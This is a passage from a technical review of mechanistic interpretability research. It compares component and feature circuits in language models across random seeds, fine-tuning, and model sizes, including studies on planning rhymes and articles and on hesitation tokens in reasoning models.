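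The runs mostly reached similar accuracy, but they didn't always give the same answers. Agreement on multiple-choice questions peaked at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, when models were just beginning to do better than chance, then settled near 0.5. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

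The study also tested how well simple classifiers could identify linguistic information, such as parts of speech and names, from the models' representations. The results changed in similar ways during training under different seeds and were highly correlated across model sizes. The runs may still have used different features, because two models can encode nouns equally clearly in unrelated directions, and the study measured changes in direction only between checkpoints of the same run.

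Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss and lower final accuracy. Studying only one of those two would have given an unrepresentative picture of training at that size.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five runs per size. They found four phases:

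| Steps | What happens between runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All runs give nearly equal probability to every token |
| 16 to 256 | Runs become more alike as they learn how often each token occurs |
| 256 to 2,000 | Runs quickly become less alike as they start to use context |
| After 2,000 | Runs slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models |

In the third phase, the models get better at prediction but grow less alike. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they started. Predictions of common words and function words such as "the" converge most, while predictions of rare words can end up further apart than at initialisation.

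The third phase includes step 1,000, when features start to form in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. Different runs may form different features at that point, but a difference in their predictions can't establish this. The paper on the new runs reports findings about behaviour, and the classifier results in *PolyPythias* are about representations. Neither study compares circuits. The paper on the new runs proposes linking its training phases to how circuits form, but leaves that for later work.

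### Component circuits after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning allows a simpler comparison, between the model before the extra training and the model after it. An early study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), examined how Llama-7B tracks objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the".

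The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads, leaving all the MLPs in place. One group of heads collects information about where the queried box appeared earlier in the text. Two more groups carry this information to the end of the prompt, where a final group uses it to attend to "apple" and retrieve the word.

They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, with all the other heads mean-ablated:

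| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The circuit from the original Llama-7B recovered at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. In the two arithmetic models, it did better than the full original model, so its heads must have become more effective at the task. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the original also improved the original's answers. Prakash and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better information about the object's position.

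But when they searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. Even if the new circuit contained every old head, the Jaccard similarity would be only 72/175, or 0.41. The models kept the original algorithm, but fine-tuning added heads to the circuit. As with the Pythia circuits, changes inside the MLPs remain an open question.

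*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examines where component circuits change during fine-tuning. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, edges were added and removed mostly in the middle layers, and early layers changed little. The study kept only edges in the top 5% by score. Because of noise near this cutoff, the pattern across layers is more informative than the number of changed edges.

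### Modelling only the change in each MLP

Crosscoders can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but they work poorly when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. Most activations stay almost the same, so a crosscoder can achieve a low loss while missing the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a loss term that prioritises directions that differ between the two models. In ten models deliberately trained to have quirks, such as belief in false facts, this method found features that caused the new behaviour.

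Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, target the MLP's computation itself. Their adapter is a transcoder that learns only the difference between the original MLP and the fine-tuned one:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + \text{TC}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Suppose that on some input, the original MLP outputs (3, 1) and the fine-tuned one outputs (3, 1.5). A normal transcoder for the fine-tuned model would have to produce (3, 1.5). The adapter has to produce only the difference, (0, 0.5), so every feature represents something that fine-tuning changed. An adapter also needs only 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries.

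The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, learned from a larger model's outputs to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Hu and colleagues trained an adapter with 8,192 features for each of the 28 layers. The training loss penalized differences from the reasoning model in both internal activations and final predictions.

To test the adapters, the researchers replaced every MLP in the reasoning model with the base model's MLP plus its adapter. As a control, they made the same replacement without the adapters, again keeping the reasoning model's attention layers and embeddings. The table shows how often each model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's.

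| Model | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs retrained directly | 8.5% |

The adapters did almost as well as MLPs retrained without a sparsity limit. They produced answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90% of its accuracy gains. The hybrid behaved much more like the base model, so the changes in attention weren't enough to produce the new reasoning behaviour.

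Only about 8% of the adapter features seemed directly related to reasoning. Far more fired on technical content or ordinary language. A language model classified the features from example texts, so the categories are a rough guide to what changed.

### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then reconsider what they just wrote. Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph for one such case. After working on a competition problem for about 1,100 tokens, the model with adapters had correctly concluded that the sum was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

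The graph's nodes are token embeddings, adapter features and logits. Influence can also pass through the base model's MLPs, which are not nodes, so an edge can include several steps of the base model's computation, unlike an edge in an ordinary transcoder graph, which represents a direct effect.

Most of the influence on "Wait" came from features that promote hesitation words. These received input from features that fire on the formatting at the start of the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, and most of their remaining input came from the token embeddings through the base model. The answer "70" had no meaningful influence, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or express doubt. So in this example, the model doesn't seem to have written "Wait" because it found a problem.

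To test this account, the researchers selected 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire on the formatting. Together these are 2.4% of all the adapter features. They removed them from the full set of adapters, or added them to the hybrid:

| Adapter features in use | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation features | 1.5 |
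| All except hesitation and formatting features | 0.5 |
| Formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and formatting features only | 8.2 |

The drop after removing the hesitation features is unsurprising, because the researchers chose them for promoting those words. The last three rows are better evidence for the graph. Each group had little effect alone, but together they produced more hesitation than the full adapters, as one would expect if the formatting features help activate the hesitation features. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

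Removing both groups also shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Suppressing the features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy.

The interventions in this feature-circuit study of fine-tuning cover long answers as well as single tokens. But the graph shows only how the MLPs changed. It can't separate the steps inside the base model, and it doesn't explain changes in attention, though the model could also have learned to check answers mainly by changing where heads attend. Hu and colleagues studied one pair of models, so other reasoning models may hesitate for different reasons.

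### The missing study of transcoders across checkpoints

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained transcoders at several pre-training checkpoints of one model and compared the resulting circuits. The studies of Pythia follow either component circuits or crosscoder features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies crosscoders to the weights of the matrix that produces the logits, not to those of the MLPs, at 32 checkpoints each of several Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B.

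The closest study is *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025). They trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and released cross-layer transcoders for these models and for three fine-tuned ones. In selected attribution graphs, the overall arrangement of features was similar whatever the share of English. Features in the middle layers tended to be shared by several languages, while those in early and late layers were more specific to one.

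The researchers compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning strengthened late features that help produce a particular language, along with the links between features. This suggests that further training can strengthen an existing feature circuit, much as it strengthened the heads that track objects in Llama-7B. But when each model has its own transcoder, some differences between the models may come from the transcoders' dictionaries, as the seed comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* suggests.

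Continuing to train the old transcoder on the new model should keep its features aligned, but those features may miss what changed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested this on models with one edited fact. After the researchers fine-tuned a cross-layer transcoder on the edited model's activations over Wikipedia text, the replacement and completeness scores barely recovered. The edit had so little effect on general text that training had almost nothing to correct. For a narrow change, the training text would need to include many examples where the two models differ.

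Transcoder adapters could be a better starting point, and Hu and colleagues suggest applying them to stages of pre-training. An adapter between two late checkpoints would use the earlier model as a fixed reference and show which MLP computations had changed. An adapter between early checkpoints would probably need about as many features as an ordinary transcoder, because most of the computation may be new.

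## Feature circuits in small and large models

Transcoders for models of different sizes share no features, so researchers compare circuits across sizes by what the features respond to and what changing them does. Hanna and Ameisen did this for five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Every MLP layer of every model had its own transcoder with 163,840 features. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model, which the transcoders didn't cover.

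The aim was to find out how large a model must be before it plans, meaning that it picks a later word first and then chooses the words before it to fit.

### What counts as planning

Some earlier researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations, and took it as evidence of planning if the probe could predict later words. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable many tokens ahead without planning anything. They set two conditions instead:

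- **Forward planning:** a representation inside the model causes it to produce a particular word or concept at some point after the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words beforehand that make the planned word fit.

Suppose a model is given "The capital of Texas" and an "Austin" feature is already active. If removing that feature stops the model from outputting "Austin" two tokens later, the model was doing forward planning. There is no backward planning, because the model would have output "is" next whatever the capital was.

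An experiment with stories supports the stricter definition. The models had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, including Qwen-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other animal in less than 10% of cases, so most of what the probe detected did not determine the choice.

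### "A" or "an"

Each prompt in the main task gave one worked example and then an unfinished sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose the right article. Of the 458 prompts, 353 needed "a" and 105 needed "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. Recall of "an" is the share of "an" prompts that the model answers with "an".

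All the models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but they differed on "an":

| Model size | Recall of "an" | Planning features active on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | The models always choose "a" | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Intermediate, and higher in the larger model | Many when the answer is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Many whether the answer is right or wrong |

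In a typical circuit from the 14B model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote the word or its beginning, "acc". These activate features that promote the right article, and the model outputs "an". The "accountant" features also fire when the concept appears in ordinary text, so they aren't specific to planning.

A second task shows that small models can do a subtraction but fail to use the result in time to choose the right verb. The prompt describes some animals, says how many leave, and ends with "Now there", so the model has to choose "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. Small models usually wrote "are" even when one remained, then gave the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog".

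The 8B model already chose "is" perfectly on this task, so the size at which planning works depends on the task. It also depends on instruction tuning. Base models, which haven't had it, were slightly better than instruction-tuned models at choosing "an" from 1.7 billion parameters up, but much worse at choosing "is".

With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", no model had a recall above 0.6 for "la". The few planning features the researchers found often fired on the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

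### Testing the planning features

To test the circuits on many prompts, the researchers classed a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They then set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right, and multiplied their activations by five on prompts that it got wrong.

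Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that called for "a". The models seem to choose "a" by default, and the planning features matter when the planned word requires "an", the less common article. As a control, the researchers randomly picked the same number of features active on the last token. Zeroing those occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them didn't help.

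Boosting an "accountant" feature could raise the logit of "an" directly, if the feature's decoder vector happens to point partly towards the output vector for "an". To isolate this direct effect, the researchers repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen. Zeroing then did less damage, and boosting hurt about as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote an article.

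Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case it isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found a similar mechanism. When they boosted the planning features in unrelated stories, the models often produced the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" in front of it. This suggests that the link from "accountant" to "an" works mainly where the prompt already calls for an article.

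A small test in Chinese gave similar results. Chinese nouns need a measure word, as in "three head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. The researchers took ten sentences and replaced the planning features of each with those of every other sentence. In the best case, the model switched to the other sentence's measure word 52% of the time. Freezing all other features cut the effect by about half.

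### A partial circuit in the middle sizes

Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models on prompts they had got wrong, so at least some of the connections from the planned word to the article must already exist in these models. The failure often happens at an earlier step, when too few planning features become active. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits nascent. In the two smallest models, hardly any planning features are active, so there is little to boost.

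A circuit persists across model sizes if both the smaller and larger models can do the task and use the same steps. For example, the component circuit for indirect objects persists in Pythia models from 160 million parameters upwards. The planning circuit for "an" instead appears as models get larger. At 0.6 billion parameters, the model can't do the task and has almost none of the circuit's features. A small model is a reasonable place to study a circuit that persists, but we can't learn much from it about a circuit it doesn't have.

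The number of features found depends on the transcoders as well as on the models. In the task with animals, the researchers found planning features for 1, 2 and 3 more often than for larger numbers. They couldn't tell whether the models lack features for the larger numbers or the transcoders miss them. The smallest models may also have features that their transcoders miss, although those transcoders are as wide as the 14B model's.

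### Rhyming couplets

Choosing an article requires planning only about a word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen used rhyming couplets to test planning over a longer span. Qwen-3 32B supplied 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each model had to add a second line that rhymed. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when only the vowel had to match. The smallest models mostly failed.

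The larger models use a fairly clear feature circuit. Take this couplet from the 14B model:

> Fury burns where calm once stayed,
> Hope flickers where the shadows laid,

1. On "stayed", the model has active features for the end of a line of verse and for the sound "-ayed".
2. It starts the second line with little sign of planning.
3. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and make attention heads look back to "stayed".
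4. The heads bring the rhyme features forward, and these promote "laid".
5. End-of-line features become active again, and the model ends the line.

The researchers' interventions supported these steps. Boosting the end-of-line features early in the second line cut the line short, and suppressing them after the rhyme made it continue. Boosting the near-the-end features made the rhyme come more than two words earlier in models above 0.6B. On couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, suppressing these features cut the share of successful rhymes from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line did less damage, as one would expect if other heads carry some of the same information.

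To test whether the model plans the rhyme, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added strengthened ones from another couplet. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, not far below their normal rate. The features therefore meet the condition for forward planning.

Backward planning is harder to test, because few words make a particular rhyme inevitable. The researchers compared two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while they steered the model towards the new sound. They removed the last word of each version and had the model complete the line while still steering it towards the new sound. If the model had planned backwards, the steered version should have made the new rhyme easier to produce, but it made almost no difference. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed the words before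 the rhyme more than random sampling did, but the changes did little to prepare for the rhyme.

There were signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in simple stories, larger models more often wrote a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it. People judged the last criterion, and the results varied with the strength of the boost.

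### Claude's rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues had found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the word. By changing this representation, the researchers changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it, so the circuit meets both conditions.

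The Qwen-3 circuit mostly carries information about a sound to the end of the line and selects a word there, while Claude's circuit represents a particular word in advance and builds the line towards it. If a larger Qwen model planned like Claude, it would do the same task by a different method, which a study of the 14B model would not have revealed.

However, size may not explain the difference. The two models come from different companies, and Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Claude result comes from a cross-layer transcoder and one chosen example, while the Qwen graphs use per-layer transcoders and up to 100 couplets per model. Running the same couplets through both models with the same kind of transcoder would be a fairer comparison.

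Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because it is hard to learn. The model needs a way to choose a later word and a separate way to prepare for it in each kind of sentence, so it may first learn easier ways to predict text. Pre-training may also do little to encourage planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output do have to continue from such mistakes, so they may learn to plan more, though the study doesn't test this.

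### Memory circuits in six models

Mao and colleagues also compared model sizes, using feature circuits in four Qwen-3 models and two Gemma-3 models. They studied memory systems, which store facts about a user and perform three operations. "Write" extracts a fact from a conversation, "manage" decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact, and "read" answers a question from what is stored. In one example, Qwen-3 0.6B overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8B model kept the fact about the car.

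For each operation, the researchers zeroed the circuit's ten main features and measured the change in the probability of the model's top answer. The table shows how much this change differed from the effect of zeroing random features in the same layers.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
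| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the smallest model has a measurable circuit for managing facts but none for writing or reading them. The manage circuit keeps the same general structure in larger Qwen models: an earlier group of layers processes the content of the two facts, and a later group chooses the action. Both groups lie deeper in the larger models. In both families, writing and reading share a cluster of features in the last few layers of models with at least 4 billion parameters.

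It looks like one circuit persists and two appear as models get larger, but a low value in the table doesn't prove that a circuit is absent. Qwen-3 0.6B still answered 34% of the questions correctly, and the researchers traced only examples that the model got right. Its read features were spread over ten layers, so zeroing ten features may remove too little to have an effect. The graphs also leave out changes in attention.

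The order may also depend on the prompts. With a second memory system, which stores facts as linked notes, the write circuit was already measurable at 0.6B.

### How alike are circuits in small and large models?

The best-known example of similar circuits in small and large models is two-step recall. Hanna and Ameisen note that the feature circuits for this task in Gemma-2 2B look much like those in Claude, a far larger model. Both go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. If the similarity is real, the two models use the same steps despite differing in size and model family.

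However, people judged this similarity by looking at diagrams of hand-grouped features, and someone who knows the Claude circuit may look for the same groups in Gemma. Interventions provide somewhat better evidence, since swapping one state's features for another's changed which capital each model named. But the models could respond alike to this swap and still differ in the shortcuts they use or in how much each step contributes.

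Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* that transcoder circuits in Llama-7B and Llama-70B share between 67% and 82% of their edges, depending on the task, when features are matched by how their activations correlate. If this result were reliable, it would be the clearest evidence that feature circuits persist in much larger models.

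The reported Jaccard similarities between the two sets of edges are inconsistent with the circuit sizes, though. For modular arithmetic, the circuit has 3,412 edges in the smaller model and 8,923 in the larger one. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller, the similarity would be only 3,412/8,923, or 0.38, but the reported value is 0.82. For factual questions, the limit is 0.53 and the reported value is 0.74. The reported values could be right only if several edges in the large circuit counted as matches for one in the small circuit, which the formula doesn't allow. There are also no confidence intervals across runs, and the code is available only on request. These results shouldn't count as evidence until someone reproduces them.

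Researchers studied component circuits in large models before they studied feature circuits there. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues examined how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Xu cites this work as showing that Chinchilla uses different specific heads than small models do for the same task. Since heads can't be matched across model sizes, it is more useful to compare their functions.

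### Same size, different circuits

Models of similar size can also depend on different types of heads, as Xu found for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on the indirect object task. These models also differ in how concentrated the work is among heads. In Pythia, one name-mover head attends to the right name about 20 times as strongly as to the repeated one. The ratio for the most selective name mover is about 4 in OLMo and 8 in OLMoE.

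A further task was to continue sequences such as days of the week. Xu ablated the five heads that attended most strongly to their own position and compared the loss in accuracy with that from random heads in the same layers:

| Model | Selected heads | Random heads, average of ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 points | −21 points |
| OLMo 1B | −81 points | −58 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 points | −21 points |

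The selected heads look important in two models and irrelevant in the third, but the random heads do a lot of damage too. In Pythia and OLMoE, the result for random heads varied by about 30 points between draws. This task is therefore weak evidence that the circuits differ.

On three of the four tasks, OLMoE depended most on heads that attend to the previous token. Xu hypothesizes that other mixture-of-experts models will do the same, but the evidence so far comes from only one such model.

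These differences limit what anyone can conclude from comparing a small model in one family with a large model in another. Comparisons within a family, like those in Pythia and Qwen-3, show the effect of size more clearly.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. They patched attention heads one at a time to measure how much each helps the model choose the right verb form, then correlated the resulting maps of important heads between languages within the same model. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the correlation averaged 0.59. English verbs change only in forms like "she speaks", and on those forms the English map was more similar to the maps of these languages.

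The researchers then repeated the analysis in models of different sizes, including five BLOOM models from 560 million to 7 billion parameters. In some model families, languages shared more of their important heads as the models grew, but in others the similarity levelled off or hardly changed. Size therefore had no consistent effect on how much languages share a component circuit for agreement. The researchers didn't match heads between models, so the result doesn't show whether a small and a large model use the same circuit for any one language.

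Training had a clearer effect. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, similarity between languages tended to rise from step 1,000 to step 300,000. Bayazit and colleagues saw the same tendency in the features of a smaller BLOOM model. Instruction tuning changed the similarity only slightly and in no consistent direction.

### More nodes but a smaller share of the edges

Two results on component circuits in Pythia seem to conflict. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits tend to have more nodes in larger models. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for a copying task kept 29 to 32% of the edges in Pythia-70M, depending on how common the words were, and only about 3% in Pythia-1.4B.

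Both can be true because a model's possible edges grow much faster than its nodes. In Pythia, a head or MLP can read from the embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers, and it can write to the logits. With $L$ layers and $k$ heads and MLPs per layer, the number of possible edges is

$$E = k^2\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + 2kL + 1$$

The first term counts connections between layers, the second counts connections from the embedding and to the logits, and the last is the direct edge from the embedding to the logits. For Pythia-70M, with 6 layers and $k = 9$, this gives 1,215 + 108 + 1 = 1,324, the number in the study. Doubling the number of layers doubles the nodes but roughly quadruples the edges.

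The last two columns of the table follow from the others:

| Model | Heads and MLPs | Possible edges | Share kept | Edges kept | Edges kept per head or MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 54 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 7.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 156 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 408 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 144 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 6.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 5.5 |

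From the smallest model to the largest, the share of edges falls to less than a tenth, but the number of edges rises more than fivefold. The last column changes much less. The circuits seem to grow roughly in line with the number of heads and MLPs, while the number of possible edges grows with the square of that number. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M, but it keeps a larger share of edges because it has fewer layers and heads.

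The comparison is still rough, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model. Moving one threshold up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same layout, yet the larger model's circuit has about a third fewer edges. That circuit was pruned with a looser threshold, and its output was further from the full model's, so it may be smaller only because the search removed more.

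Counting nodes is even less informative for feature circuits, because the count depends on the dictionary and on any cap on the size of the graph. Mao and colleagues used a better measure, the number of features they had to zero before the effect stopped growing. For the write circuit in Qwen-3 4B, the effect levelled off after about 20 features. In the 8B model, it grew from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with 100, and was still rising. In the 14B model, it peaked at 0.426 with 50. Larger models therefore seem to spread this computation over more features, which would explain why zeroing only ten has less effect in them than in the 4B model. The researchers report this test only for the write circuit. A similar test of the manage circuit could show whether it has almost disappeared in the 14B model or has only spread out.
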